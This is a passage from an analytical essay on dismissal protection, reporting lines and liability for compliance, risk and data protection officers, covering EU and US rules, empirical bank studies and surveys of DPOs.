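In 2022 the EU applied the bank model to online services through the Digital Services Act. The act's strictest rules cover platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. These companies must assess the risks that their services create for society, such as the spread of illegal content or harm to children, and take measures to reduce them. Article 41 requires each company to have a compliance function independent of its operations.

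Much of Article 41 follows the bank directive almost word for word. The compliance function must have "sufficient authority, stature and resources", and its head must be an independent senior manager who reports directly to the management body. The company may not remove the head without that body's prior approval. It must also give the head's name and contact details to the European Commission and the national regulator. The Digital Markets Act, a competition law for the largest technology companies, contains a similar provision.

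Article 76 requires the management body to approve a removal in its *supervisory* function, but Article 41, which is copied from it, requires only the management body's approval. Many of the platforms operate in the EU through an Irish subsidiary, whose directors may well be executives of the group. In that case, the managers whom the compliance head monitors could also approve the compliance head's removal. Article 41 therefore seems weaker than Article 76 in the part that matters most for independence.

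Platform compliance officers have broader tasks than a DPO. They advise staff and monitor compliance, but they must also ensure that the company identifies its risks properly and takes reasonable and effective measures against them. If the company neglects a risk, the compliance head has therefore arguably failed too. Under the Digital Services Act, however, fines of up to 6% of worldwide turnover fall on the company, not the compliance head.

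Each company must also pay for an independent audit every year and publish the report. The first reports appeared in late 2024. The auditors rate compliance with each obligation, including those in Article 41, as positive, positive with comments or negative. They can check the reporting line, the officers' qualifications and whether the internal rules require board approval for a removal. They can't learn much about whether the protection works unless the company has tried to remove someone. The compliance officers also organise and supervise the audit, so the auditors are assessing the people who manage their work. Although a positive opinion on Article 41 is good evidence that the post exists, it is therefore only weak evidence that the officer can safely disagree.

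The Commission's first fine, €120 million against X in December 2025, did not test the article either. It concerned X's verification badges, its advertising archive and researchers' access to data.

### The board in place of the labour court

A CRO in a dispute with the chief executive can take it to the directors while still in office, whereas the DPO in *Leistritz* waited four years for a final ruling.

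The GDPR protects an officer better than banking law does when the board itself wants the officer gone, because it bans dismissing a DPO for unwelcome advice even if every director votes to do so. In a genuine reorganisation, however, a European bank would still need its board's approval to remove its head of risk, while the GDPR alone would not prevent a DPO's dismissal.

The bank model also suits a more senior officer. A CRO helps run the company, and a court would find it awkward to force a chief executive to work with someone they no longer trust. Directors know the business and can decide quickly. A just-cause rule makes more sense for a mid-level adviser whom the board has never met.

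The supervisor's role is harder to transfer to another industry. Supervisors inspect large banks continually, can see board papers and may ask why a risk executive left. Germany's overstretched privacy regulators could hardly do the same. Without a supervisor that notices a removal and has the power to respond, only the board itself enforces the requirement that it consent to the removal.

### Whether the officer should be liable

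Protection against removal makes it safer for an officer to speak up, but an officer who is hard to dismiss may still prefer to stay on good terms with the chief executive. Liability gives the officer a reason to speak up anyway, because an officer who keeps quiet could be fined personally. It also gives the officer a useful argument in meetings, since colleagues may find "I would have to answer for this" easier to accept than a lecture about prudence.

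American regulators have used their general powers over bank employees to penalize a CRO personally. In January 2020 Michael Loughlin, the former CRO of Wells Fargo, agreed to pay $1.25 million to settle the OCC's case against him over the bank's sales practices. Employees had opened large numbers of accounts that customers had not asked for. Without personal penalties, the bank's shareholders would have borne the whole cost.

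One objection is that liability may punish the wrong person. A CRO may advise against a loan that others then make, and regulators may find it easier to blame the officer in charge of risk than to work out who decided what. Good candidates may then avoid the job or demand higher pay. Those who accept may protect themselves by writing long memos and objecting to everything, which makes their real warnings harder to recognise. They may also become less candid with the supervisor, since what they disclose could become evidence against them.

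More fundamentally, liability conflicts with independence. An officer who is liable for the outcome will want control over the decision, which leads to the kind of conflict of interests at issue in *X-FAB Dresden*.

Independence and liability can probably coexist if officers are liable only for what they personally control. An officer can always report a serious problem to the board, so it seems fair to penalise one who conceals it. The case of Thomas Haider, the former compliance chief of the money transfer company MoneyGram, fits this principle. Haider had the power to cut off outlets that appeared to be involved in fraud and admitted failing to do so in specific cases. He settled in 2017 for $250,000 and a three-year ban from compliance work at money transmitters. Britain's reasonable-steps test allows a similar distinction. For a CRO without a veto, the reasonable step may be to object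 clearly and take the matter to the board, and it would be hard to justify penalising one who did that and was overruled.

### Changes in who must have a protected officer

In 2018 Congress raised the asset threshold at which banks automatically face the Federal Reserve's stricter standards from $50 billion to $250 billion, and let the Fed decide whether to apply them to banks with between $100 billion and $250 billion. Congress also raised the threshold at which banks must have a risk committee from $10 billion to $50 billion. The Fed updated its regulations to match in *Prudential Standards for Large Bank Holding Companies, Savings and Loan Holding Companies* (2019), published in the Federal Register.

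The change left the CRO requirement almost intact. The requirement previously applied to holding companies with at least $50 billion in assets. Section 252.33 of the Code of Federal Regulations now begins at $100 billion, but section 252.22 imposes nearly identical duties, including the double reporting line, on holding companies between $50 billion and $100 billion.

Bank chief risk officers' protection against removal is at greater risk than the post itself. In December 2025, the OCC proposed raising the threshold for the heightened standards from $50 billion to $700 billion, which would reduce the number of banks covered from 38 to eight (Federal Register, 2025). The agency thinks the standards are so prescriptive that the burden may be justified only for the largest and most complex banks, and it expects the other banks to design arrangements that fit them better. It also asked for comments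 on whether to rescind the standards altogether. Under the proposal, it would keep the power to apply them to a smaller bank, but expects to use it only in "extraordinary circumstances".

In its Federal Register proposal, the OCC says that other rules, including section 252.33, already encourage good governance. Section 252.33 does cover the risk committee and the CRO's reporting line, but it doesn't give the board a say over the CRO's removal. At the 30 banks that would leave the scheme, that protection would depend largely on each bank's own policies. The OCC's *2026 Bulletins* (2026) list no final version of the proposal up to 13 November 2026, so the $50 billion threshold appears to be still in place.

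In 2023 the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which supervises many state-chartered banks, proposed governance standards for the banks it supervises with at least $10 billion in assets. It withdrew the proposal in March 2025.

In August 2026 two American supervisors, the OCC and the FDIC, also adopted a rule that, according to Law360's *OCC, FDIC Raise Bar For Examiners To Criticize Banks*, directs examiners towards material financial risks and away from concerns about process and documentation. A CRO's independence is largely a matter of process until something goes wrong, so an examiner who finds that a bank has bypassed its CRO may now have less scope to object before losses appear. Supporters of the change think that examiners had been studying committee charters while missing obvious financial dangers.

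The Federal Reserve is reconsidering its own thresholds. Michelle Bowman, its vice chair for supervision, suggested in early 2026 that they should rise with nominal GDP, the size of the economy before adjusting for inflation (Banking Dive). In September, the Chinese newspaper 证券时报 relayed a Reuters report that the Fed was considering raising its $700 billion tier to about $1 trillion and the $100 billion trigger for some requirements to about $150 billion (*美联储，酝酿大动作*, 2026). Banks complained that crossing the $100 billion line could cost them tens of millions of dollars a year in staff and systems. Bowman testified on 1 December 2026 that the proposal was still being prepared and would include an adjustment every five years (EconoTimes, *Federal Reserve Nears Basel III Proposal and GSIB Surcharge Framework*).

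It is unclear whether the CRO thresholds will change too. If the Fed raised only the $100 billion threshold in section 252.33 and extended section 252.22 to the companies that dropped out, they would still need a CRO who reports to the board. The $50 billion threshold for the risk committee is in the Dodd-Frank Act itself, so only Congress can raise it.

Britain has kept personal liability but wants to make the regime cheaper. In July 2025 the Treasury and the regulators proposed requiring advance approval for fewer roles and relaxing the rule on temporary replacements. A bank can already fill an unexpected vacancy for 12 weeks without approval. Under the proposal, it would only have to apply for approval within the 12 weeks, and an unapproved replacement, including a CRO, could stay in the post beyond that period while the regulators decided.

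The EU's 2024 amendment to its bank law, which introduced the written statements of managers' duties, also extended protection to the heads of compliance and internal audit. They cannot be removed without the supervisory board's approval. Member states had to apply the new rule from January 2026.

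## What statistical studies of banks found

Banks offer the best statistical evidence on whether a risk officer reduces risk. There are many banks, they report their accounts to regulators in a standard form, and listed banks disclose who their senior executives are and how much the best paid earn. Researchers can therefore compare banks with and without a CRO, and banks with high-ranking and low-ranking CROs.

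The results conflict. American banks with stronger risk functions came through the 2008 crisis better, but the few large banks that still had no CRO when Congress passed the Dodd-Frank Act don't seem to have become safer by appointing one. There is also some evidence that having a CRO encouraged banks to take more risk. These studies compare banks by whether they have a CRO and how much standing the post has. They don't measure how hard the CRO is to remove, so they are only indirect evidence about dismissal protection.

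### How to measure a bank's risk

Most of the studies infer a bank's risk from its share price. The simplest measure is volatility, the standard deviation of the share's daily returns. Tail risk is the average loss on the worst 5% of trading days in a year, about 12 days. It is a better measure for judging CROs, because a bank has to take some risk to earn money and a CRO's main job is to prevent very large losses.

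Some researchers also use the probability that the bank will default within a year, as estimated by the rating company Moody's, or the amount of derivatives the bank holds for trading. Derivatives are contracts whose value depends on something else, such as an interest rate or a pool of loans.

Share prices reflect only the risks that investors notice. A bank may look safe for years while it builds up bad loans, and if a CRO stops a plan that investors never hear about, the share price won't reflect it.

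### Stronger risk functions and smaller losses

Ellul and Yerramilli (2012) tested whether banks with strong and independent risk functions had lower tail risk. Their paper, *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, appeared in the *Journal of Finance* in 2013. It covers 72 listed American bank holding companies, which held 78% of the banking system's assets at the end of 2007.

For each bank and each year from 1994 to 2009, the authors collected six facts from company filings. Four concern the CRO: whether the bank had one, whether the CRO was an executive officer, whether the CRO was among the five best-paid executives, and how the CRO's pay compared with the chief executive's. The other two concern the board committee that oversees risk: whether any independent director on it had experience in finance, and whether it met more often than the average committee.

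The risk management index combines the six facts by principal component analysis, which chooses the weights so that the combined score captures as much as possible of what the facts have in common. The researchers therefore did not have to decide which facts matter most. But the weights depend on which features tend to occur together, so a feature can have a large weight even if it does not reduce risk.

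Some of the pay data are estimates, because companies must disclose pay only for their five best-paid executives. The study assumes that a CRO outside that group earned slightly less than the fifth. It also counts a chief credit, lending or compliance officer as a CRO if the job covered risk across the whole company. By this broad definition, 40% of the banks had a CRO in 1994 and all of them did by 2008, six years before the Federal Reserve made the post compulsory. CROs gained seniority more slowly, and even in 2009 only 43.5% of the banks had a CRO among their five best-paid executives.

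A bank that scored one standard deviation higher on the index had 5.4% lower tail risk the following year. Comparing each bank with itself over time gave a figure of 13.2%. The average bank in the sample lost 4.7% on its worst days, so reductions of this size would bring that loss to about 4.4% or 4.1%, which is a worthwhile improvement but hardly enough to save a failing bank.

The study also compared the banks' scores in 2005 and 2006 with their results in 2007 and 2008. Banks that had scored one standard deviation higher before the crisis had 10.6% lower tail risk during it. They also had fewer bad loans, higher profits and better share returns. They did not clearly hold fewer of the risky mortgage securities at the centre of the crisis, because an apparent difference largely disappeared after adjusting for the disproportionately large holdings of the biggest banks.

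Individual scores show how loose the relationship is. Citigroup fits the pattern, as it scored well below average before the crisis and needed a government rescue. But Wachovia scored above average and still had to sell itself to Wells Fargo in 2008. Wells Fargo, which had the highest score of all, had a scandal over accounts that customers had not requested. An index built to explain falls in the share price may miss that kind of misconduct entirely.

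The estimates also changed between versions of the paper. In the first draft, which Ellul and Yerramilli (2010) circulated under the same title, a rise of one standard deviation in the index reduced a bank's tail risk by 0.62 standard deviations. In the later version, the estimate works out at about 0.19. Part of the difference comes from a new definition of tail risk and a longer sample period, but the change suggests that the size of the effect depends a good deal on the researchers' choices.

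### Which parts of the index matter

The study would be more useful to lawmakers if it showed which features of a risk function reduce risk. The *Internet Appendix for "Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk"* (2012) replaced the index with two separate measures. The first was the CRO's pay relative to the chief executive's, as a sign of the CRO's power, and the second was the quality of the board's oversight, based on the risk committee's experience and how often it met.

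Banks that paid their CRO relatively well had somewhat lower tail risk than other banks, although the evidence was weak. In comparisons of the same bank over time, neither measure had a statistically significant effect, meaning one too large to put down to chance. In the crisis years, banks with better-paid CROs had higher profits. Lower tail risk, fewer bad loans and better share returns were associated mainly with better oversight by the board.

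This last result suggests that a CRO's warnings are more effective if the directors who receive them understand finance and meet often, though the data can't show whether any CRO gave such a warning. The result matters for any rule that relies on directors to protect the officer.

The 13.2% estimate is sensitive to how the index was constructed. Ellul and Yerramilli recalculated the index's weights every year, so a bank's score could change even if nothing at the bank had. When they used one fixed set of weights, the estimated effect within banks halved and was no longer statistically significant. The same happened when they added a seventh component to the index, whether the managers' main risk committee reported directly to the board. The differences between banks remained after both changes, but those are the differences that a bank's general culture could most easily explain.

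### Whether caution came first

A bank's caution may lead it both to promote its CRO and to lend more safely. This is an example of endogeneity, in which a third factor affects both the supposed cause and the outcome. Ellul and Yerramilli discuss two forms of it, which would bias their results in opposite directions.

A bank's culture may determine both its appetite for risk and the strength of its risk function, which would make CROs look more effective than they are. This is called the business model channel. In the hedging channel, a bank that plans to take large risks hires a strong CRO to control them. CROs would then look less effective than they are, because the strongest would work at the riskiest banks.

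The study used the Russian financial crisis of 1998 to judge which was more common. The banks that suffered most in 1998 had weaker risk functions than other banks in the following decade and improved them no faster. If banks adjusted their controls to their risks, these banks should have strengthened their risk functions most. The result fits the business model channel, so the worry about cautious banks is real.

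Comparing a bank only with itself over time removes the influence of a permanent culture, but not the influence of changes in culture. For example, a new chief executive might promote the CRO and sell the riskiest assets in the same year, and the fall in risk would then appear to result from the CRO's promotion.

To deal with this, the study used an instrument, something that leads banks to strengthen their risk function but affects their risk in no other way. It was the average rise in the index between 1998 and 2000 among other banks of similar size. This assumes that a bank tends to follow its peers, while its peers' choices don't depend on its own appetite for risk. Stronger risk functions were still associated with lower tail risk, and the effect over 2001 to 2010 was close to the 13.2% estimate. But it was significant only at the 10% level, a lenient standard, and the instrument only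 just passed the usual test of whether it predicts the index well enough.

The instrument is also valid only if similar-sized banks have nothing else in common that affects their later risk, and they probably do. In 1999 Congress lifted some restrictions on combining banking with other financial business. This mattered more to large banks than to small ones and may have changed both their risk management and their risks. Ellul and Yerramilli claim only that changes in banks' appetite for risk can't explain their whole result, which seems fair.

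### A natural experiment with the Dodd-Frank Act

A legal mandate allows a better test because banks do not choose whether to have the officer. In *Causal Impact of Risk Oversight Functions on Bank Risk*, Balasubramanyan, Daniel and colleagues (2019) treated the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 as a natural experiment, an event outside the researchers' control that affects some banks but not others. The rules at the time required a risk committee at banks with at least $10 billion in assets and a CRO at those with at least $50 billion. The sample contains 980 annual observations from 94 listed banks between 2005 and 2015.

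The first method, difference-in-differences, compares the change in one group with the change in another. Suppose that Bank A had no CRO before the law and Bank B already had one, and that after the law A's daily volatility fell from 4% to 2% and B's from 3% to 2%. A's new CRO didn't cause the whole fall of two points, because the end of the financial crisis made every bank's shares less volatile. B's fall of one point is an estimate of how much A's volatility would have fallen anyway, and the method attributes the remaining one point to A's CRO. This is correct only if volatility at the two banks would otherwise have changed by the same amount.

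The second method, regression discontinuity, compares banks just above and just below a legal threshold. A bank with $9.9 billion in assets is much like one with $10.1 billion, except that only the larger bank must have a risk committee. In another invented example, volatility averages 2.0% just below the threshold and 1.7% just above it. If there is no similar drop at other asset sizes, the committee probably caused the 0.3 percentage point difference.

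In the real data, 23 banks had more than $50 billion in assets both when the act became law and when the size test applied in 2014. Nineteen of them already had a CRO in 2010, so the estimates of the effect of a mandatory CRO come from the other four.

Average volatility at those four banks fell from 2.5% before the law to 1.3% afterwards. At the 19 banks that already had a CRO, it fell from 3.2% to 1.7%. The drop was 0.3 points smaller at the four banks, a difference that chance could easily explain. After adjustment for size, profitability, capital and other bank features, the gap grew to 0.4 points, or 23% of the typical bank's volatility, and became highly statistically significant. Taken literally, this result means that appointing a CRO because of the law made a bank riskier than it would otherwise have been.

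The table gives the estimated effect of each requirement on several measures of risk. A minus sign means risk fell, and an asterisk marks estimates significant at the 1% level.

| Measure of risk | New risk committee | New CRO |
|---|---|---|
| Volatility, percentage points | +0.1 | +0.4* |
| Tail risk, percentage points | +0.4 | +1.0* |
| Probability of default, percentage points | −0.12 | +0.11 |
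| Derivatives held for trading, as a multiple of assets | +0.19 | +1.43 |
| Volatility, without 2008 and 2009 | 0.0 | −0.1 |
| Probability of default, without 2008 and 2009 | −0.24* | −0.05 |
| Derivatives held for trading, without 2008 and 2009 | +0.15 | +1.92 |

The rise in volatility after a CRO's appointment disappears when the two worst years of the crisis are excluded. The banks that already had a CRO had suffered more in those years, so their shares had further to recover. Volatility fell by almost the same proportion in both groups, 47% and 48%. The method requires the two groups to move in parallel, and they did not. The apparent harm probably arose because the crisis hit them differently.

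The test of risk committees is stronger, with 14 banks that had to create one and 38 that already had one. It found no effect on volatility or tail risk. The regression discontinuity test of banks with $3 billion to $17 billion in assets also found no jump in volatility at the $10 billion threshold.

The probability of default is an exception. Without the crisis years, the estimates by Balasubramanyan and colleagues still show a significant fall of 0.24 percentage points at banks that created a committee, although they write in their conclusion that the improvement disappears. A fall of that size is large for a measure whose median is 0.41%, but it is one result among many, and the regression discontinuity test doesn't confirm it.

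The regression discontinuity test was impossible for CROs because there were only two usable banks just below the $50 billion threshold and one just above it. The paper's abstract nevertheless reports that neither requirement had an effect near its threshold.

One reason for the shortage is that many banks appointed a CRO before they had to. Banks with a CRO make up 60% of the bank-years in the study, but banks above $50 billion make up only about a quarter, so many smaller banks must have appointed one without being required to. The American requirement to have a CRO mostly formalized what large banks were already doing.

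### What four banks can't tell

The finding of no effect does not rule out a useful reduction in risk. Without the crisis years, the estimated effect of a new CRO is a fall in volatility of 0.1 percentage points, with a wide margin of error. The published figures are rounded, but they are consistent with a fall of more than a tenth of the typical bank's volatility, which is about the size of the effects on tail risk that Ellul and Yerramilli estimated (5% to 13%). The standard tests also tend to overstate precision when so few banks receive the treatment, which is a further reason to distrust the statistically significant increase in risk.

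Another problem is the study's definition of a CRO. Balasubramanyan and colleagues counted any executive whose title contained the word "risk", so they included chief credit risk officers but not chief credit officers, regardless of their duties. A bank that complied only by adding "risk" to its chief credit officer's title would count as having created the post. Such misclassification usually makes a real effect look smaller.

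Company filings also didn't show whether the CRO had the required experience or reported to both the chief executive and the risk committee, as the Federal Reserve's rule intended. The results therefore reflect the effect of the CRO title more than the effect of the post the rule describes.

The timing also makes the results harder to interpret. The study divided the banks by whether they had a CRO in July 2010, but the Federal Reserve didn't propose the requirement until December 2011, and it took effect only in January 2015. A bank that appointed a CRO in early 2011 may have done so because of the crisis or because international principles recommended it. A bank that waited for the deadline had a CRO for only one year of the data, which is little time for a new executive to change how a bank lends.

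In the same years, the Dodd-Frank Act also introduced stress tests, which estimate whether a bank could survive a severe recession, and the Volcker rule, which restricts trading for the bank's own profit. The comparison removes the effects of these reforms only if they affected both groups of banks equally. If the banks that already had a CRO also had larger trading businesses, the Volcker rule would have reduced their risk more and made the new CROs look less effective.

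Balasubramanyan and colleagues suggest two reasons why the mandate might have had no overall effect. Closer monitoring may have led some banks to conclude that they were taking too much risk and others that they were taking too little. Or banks may have appointed a CRO without giving the officer any power, although the researchers wonder how likely this is when supervisors watch banks so closely.

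One study counted how often the word "risk" appeared in documents for shareholders, as a proxy for attention to risk. The average rose from 170 times in 2005 to 322 in 2015. It rose both at banks that had to create the new posts and at banks that already had them, with no significant difference between the two groups. Either symbolic compliance or a sincere reaction to the crisis could explain the increase.

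The study makes it unlikely that just giving someone the title of chief risk officer (CRO) greatly changes a bank. It can't show whether a CRO with real standing would have reduced risk at the four banks, or whether the other 19 became safer when they appointed theirs.

### How appointing a monitor might increase risk

The sociologists Kim Pernell, Jiwook Jung and Frank Dobbin argue in *The Hazards of Expert Control* (2017) that CROs helped cause the risk-taking they were supposed to restrain. Their study of large American banks from 1995 to 2010 focused on new, complex derivatives whose dangers nobody had yet tested. It found that banks used more of these derivatives after hiring a CRO.

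According to UC Irvine's *Be Careful What You Regulate* (2015), a summary of a talk by Dobbin, many of these banks had appointed a CRO in response to the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, passed after accounting scandals at Enron and other companies. Earlier research had found that compliance professionals tend to exaggerate the danger of government sanctions, which makes their role more important and their employers more careful than the law requires. Dobbin thinks CROs behaved differently because of their training.

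Chief risk officers (CROs) had learned to maximise risk-adjusted returns, the profit a bank earns per unit of risk. Someone with this aim sees a bank that stays far below its risk limit as wasting an opportunity. Pernell told the American Sociological Association that CROs "rebranded themselves" and set out to raise profits by shrinking banks' safety margins. Derivatives let them raise risk to the allowed limit.

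As a second mechanism, Pernell, Jung and Dobbin suggest that organisations do something similar to moral licensing, which is psychologists' term for people's tendency to feel freer to behave badly after they have done something good. In Pernell's account for the University of Toronto, other managers took the new senior post as a sign that someone was already taking care of risk, so the managers of trading desks had less reason to police themselves.

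The two mechanisms need different remedies. If the problem is the CRO's own agenda, lawmakers could change it through the officer's duties and pay, as the Federal Reserve's rule on CRO pay is already meant to do. Licensing would be harder to prevent, because it could happen even with a perfectly cautious officer, and a more prominent officer could make it worse. It might also occur with other monitors, for example if a data protection officer's colleagues stop thinking about privacy. The three-lines model is partly a defence against licensing, since it leaves the business units responsible for the risks they take.

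Both mechanisms predict an increase in the derivatives a bank holds, so figures on holdings can't easily separate them. The figures also don't rule out the reverse explanation. A bank that intends to expand into derivatives has good reason to hire a CRO first, in which case the increase would follow the appointment without being caused by it. Ellul and Yerramilli found that banks with larger derivatives businesses tended to have stronger risk functions, which fits this explanation as well.

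CROs also weren't the only influence. *The Rise of Risky Derivatives* (Dobbin 2016), an earlier version of the argument, gave more weight to other powerful groups, including chief executives and fund managers. Balasubramanyan and colleagues, who measured derivatives because of this research, found larger derivatives holdings at the four banks that had to appoint a CRO, but the estimate was far too imprecise to support or refute the theory.

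### The post, its strength and the bank's choice

The studies conflict less than their titles suggest, because they compare different things. All the banks in Ellul and Yerramilli's sample had a CRO by 2008, so having one can't explain why some did better than others that year. The index in their study mainly measures the CRO's rank and pay and the quality of the board committee. Balasubramanyan and colleagues tested only whether a bank had someone with the title of CRO. The title could do little by itself even if a senior CRO with an attentive board does some good.

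Two other studies also suggest that a risk officer's actual standing matters more than formal arrangements. According to Balasubramanyan and colleagues, Aebi, Sabato and Schmid found in 2012 that banks whose CRO reported to the board had better share returns in 2007 and 2008, but that having a risk committee made no difference. This is the most direct evidence that a reporting line matters, although it covers returns in only one crisis and the same doubt about cautious banks applies. Ellul and Yerramilli cite a 2009 finding by Keys and colleagues that mortgages defaulted less often when the lender's risk manager received a larger share of top executives' pay.

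Companies can create ineffective posts even when no law requires them. Hines and Peters, whose 2015 study Balasubramanyan and colleagues also summarise, examined financial institutions that voluntarily formed a risk committee between 1994 and 2008 and concluded that the effect was largely symbolic. Their finding is a reason to doubt that officers work when banks choose them and fail when the law imposes them, a pattern that would support critics of mandates.

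It is also hard to tell which banks appointed a CRO by choice. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act didn't require banks to have one, but many appointed one in response to it, and supervisors can press a bank to do something long before a rule requires it. Purely voluntary adoption may be rare in such a closely supervised industry, so the spread of CROs before 2014 is a poor guide to what unsupervised companies would do.

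The choice of risk measure explains some of the remaining disagreement. A bank can hold more derivatives and still lose less on its worst days if it uses some of them to offset other risks or has a sound loan book. In their 2010 draft, Ellul and Yerramilli reported that banks with stronger risk functions traded fewer derivatives during the crisis, which would have contradicted Pernell, Jung and Dobbin. That difference was no longer significant in the 2012 version, which adjusted more fully for the size of the largest banks.

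## What surveys, inspections and interviews show about privacy officers

Researchers study data protection officers through questionnaires, regulators' inspections and fines, and interviews with people who do privacy work. They can't study them the way they study bank risk officers, because share prices don't reflect how well an organisation protects personal data. The evidence from these sources covers the officers' working conditions much better than their effect on violations.

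### The regulators' joint survey of 2023

In 2023, 25 privacy regulators in the European Economic Area (the EU plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway) examined how organisations appoint and treat their DPOs. The regulators cooperate in the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), whose *2023 Coordinated Enforcement Action Designation and Position of Data Protection Officers* (2024) combines their findings. The regulators sent questionnaires to almost 62,000 organisations and DPOs and received 17,490 answers, 15,108 from organisations and 2,382 from DPOs. Some regulators, including those of Spain and Belgium, wrote to every registered DPO, while others, including those of France and Sweden, questioned a small number of organisations as part of formal investigations.

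Only 12 organisations admitted that they had no DPO although the law required one. Some said they hired an expert when they saw a need, and others said their DPO had quit and they couldn't find another. The EDPB thinks the true number is much higher. Few organisations will admit to their own regulator that they are breaking the law, and a regulator that works from its register of DPOs won't reach organisations that never appointed one.

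The public sector did worse than the private sector on resources. Four regulators questioned only private companies, and on average 91% of their respondents considered the DPO's resources sufficient. Among the six regulators that questioned public bodies, the average was 66%. DPOs in the public sector were also less likely to have a deputy or a budget. In the median country, 46% of DPOs worked full time.

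Conflicts of interest appear to be common. In seven countries, more than a fifth of respondents placed their DPO in top management, where the DPO is likely to make the same decisions about data that they must review. In the median country, a third of respondents had their DPO draft and carry out data protection impact assessments, though a DPO is only supposed to advise on them.

The GDPR bans instructing DPOs on how to do their work, but 14% of respondents in the median country said that their DPO received such instructions. In eight countries the share exceeded 20%. On average, 17% said that they didn't expect the DPO to report to top management, and the most common frequency of reporting was once or twice a year. Between zero and 4.35% of respondents, depending on the country, reported that a DPO had been dismissed or penalised for doing the job.

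Ten of the regulators considered these results satisfactory overall, while four, including Finland's and Greece's, thought awareness and compliance were low or insufficient.

### What the organisations' answers may hide

Most of the answers about instructions and retaliation came from the organisations that would have given the instructions or retaliated. In Austria, every answer came from an organisation rather than from a DPO, according to the national reports that the EDPB (2024) published with its findings. Organisations under formal investigation had even more reason to present themselves well, and their answers were more favourable than those in the anonymous mass surveys.

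The European averages also need caution because the EDPB averaged the national percentages, so a country with ten answers counts as much as the one with 10,257.

An anonymous survey of 1,120 DPOs gives a less favourable picture. A polling company conducted it in April and May 2024 for the Confederation of European Data Protection Organisations (CEDPO), which represents DPOs. *In the DPO's Own Words*, by Gaullier, Gilligan and colleagues, presents the results. The table compares them with the two groups of answers in the regulators' survey.

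| Share of respondents reporting that | Organisations, EDPB survey | DPOs, EDPB survey | DPOs, CEDPO survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| the organisation consults the DPO on data protection issues all the time | 28% | 21% | 15% |
| the DPO always has enough information | 55% | 40% | 36% |
| the organisation follows the DPO's advice "very well" (EDPB) or "always" (CEDPO) | 61% | 47% | 36% |

The three groups came from different mixes of countries, and the last question differed between the surveys, so the gaps are only a rough guide to how much organisations exaggerate. But the organisations gave the most favourable answer every time, and the DPOs who answered anonymously gave the least favourable.

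### Pressure short of dismissal

The CEDPO survey also asked about milder forms of pressure. A fifth of the DPOs had worried about their future in the organisation because of their work, and 18% had feared a bad reaction from management. The same share had been told how to handle a case, including what result to reach. Nine percent had experienced threats or pressure, and 6% had suffered a penalty, such as a missed promotion. Fifty-seven percent had experienced none of these.

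Some DPOs described interference with their work. Management had stopped 16% from working on a project that the DPO had just found to be non-compliant, and had forbidden 6% to contact the regulator. About 1% returned from leave to find that someone had changed their negative impact assessment to a positive one and left their name on it.

Dismissal protection seems to have done little to prevent such pressure. In Germany, where the just-cause rule protects many DPOs, 22% had worried about their future, compared with 19% in France, which has no such rule. German DPOs were also more likely to report threats or pressure (13%, compared with 5% in France). But 85% of German DPOs could take a dissenting opinion straight to top management, compared with 52% of French DPOs, many of whom had to go through their line manager first.

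One explanation is that officers who are hard to dismiss object more often and so provoke more conflict. But the German respondents were also far more experienced (half had been DPOs for over eight years), so the just-cause rule may explain little of the difference.

In CEDPO's survey, 65% of respondents called the job stressful, but DPOs with a grievance may have been more likely to take part, and CEDPO wants its members to have more support. In an earlier French survey, which covered 2021 and whose results the data protection authority CNIL (2024) has published, DPOs were satisfied with their work, proud of it and seldom exposed to severe tension or stress. Rasle (2023), in *Il faut sauver le soldat DPO !*, examined DPOs whose employers had isolated them, pushed them out or dismissed them, some of whom became depressed. These cases show that the pressure on DPOs can be severe, but they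 can't be used to estimate how common such severe pressure is.

In CEDPO's survey, 48% of DPOs said they would consider telling the regulator if their employer compromised their independence, and 50% said they would not. Regulators therefore probably never hear of many such cases.

### Too little time

Lack of time affects many more DPOs than threats do. In the newest large survey, CNIL's *Les DPO à l’heure de l’IA* (2026), 2,390 French DPOs responded in November 2025. Among those who worked as employees for one organisation or a group of organisations, 85% did the job part-time, and 60% spent a quarter of their working hours or less on it. Of all respondents, 77% worked alone and 66% had no budget.

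A DPO may be part-time because a small organisation has little to monitor, rather than because of neglect. CNIL's survey groups DPOs into three types by time, experience, resources and size of employer. Only 16% were specialists, who typically did little else, had a budget and worked for an organisation with at least 1,000 staff. About a third were occasional DPOs, who had very little time for the role, and only 4% of them had a budget. The rest fell in between.

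The specialists were also more involved in decisions. In organisations that used or planned to use AI, 72% of the specialists took part in AI projects always or often, compared with 43% of the occasional DPOs. Organisations that pay for a specialist may take privacy more seriously, so the extra time need not be the cause of the greater involvement.

CNIL invited all of the roughly 38,000 designated DPOs to take part, and about 6% replied. It considers the sample representative because the respondents resembled those of its previous survey. But both surveys may have attracted the same kinds of officer, and the busiest may have had no time to answer.

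Other surveys from 2026 also point to tight resources. ISACA (2026), a professional association, surveyed more than 1,800 privacy professionals worldwide, and 65% said their job was more stressful than five years earlier. SecurityBrief UK's *European privacy teams warn of cuts amid rising risks* (2026) reported that 44% of the European respondents called their team underfunded and 54% expected further budget cuts. In Luxembourg, 24% of DPOs had their own budget, according to Solutions Magazine's *An interesting study by PwC Luxembourg*. That figure comes from very few people, because only about half of the 56 respondents to PwC Luxembourg's *Out of the shadows* (2026) were DPOs or combined the role with information security.

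The GDPR sets no minimum budget or hours for data protection officers, and the surveys suggest that many organisations have taken advantage of this. The surveys also suggest that requiring organisations to appoint an officer isn't enough to ensure that the officer has time to do the work.

### Fines over the officer's independence

Regulators can fine an organisation that breaks the rules on DPOs up to €10 million, or 2% of its worldwide turnover if that is higher, but actual fines have been far smaller.

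In April 2020 Belgium's regulator fined Proximus, the country's largest telecommunications operator, €50,000 because its data protection officer was also its director of audit, risk and compliance (Cleary Gottlieb, *The Dilemma of the Part-Time DPO*, 2020). The investigation began after Proximus reported a data breach. The regulator did not consider the breach itself a violation (De Bandt, *The Belgian DPA imposes a fine of EUR 50,000 on Proximus*).

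Proximus argued that its DPO made no decisions about the processing of personal data. The regulator found that the head of a department is at least partly responsible for the data it processes, so the DPO could not independently supervise the three departments he or she headed. It also found that Proximus had involved the DPO sufficiently in its data protection work, according to the Report on Supply Chain Compliance (2020). The company was therefore fined for how it had arranged the post, without anyone having to show that the conflict had distorted any advice. The fine was the Belgian regulator's highest at the time, according to the German privacy blog datenschutz notizen.

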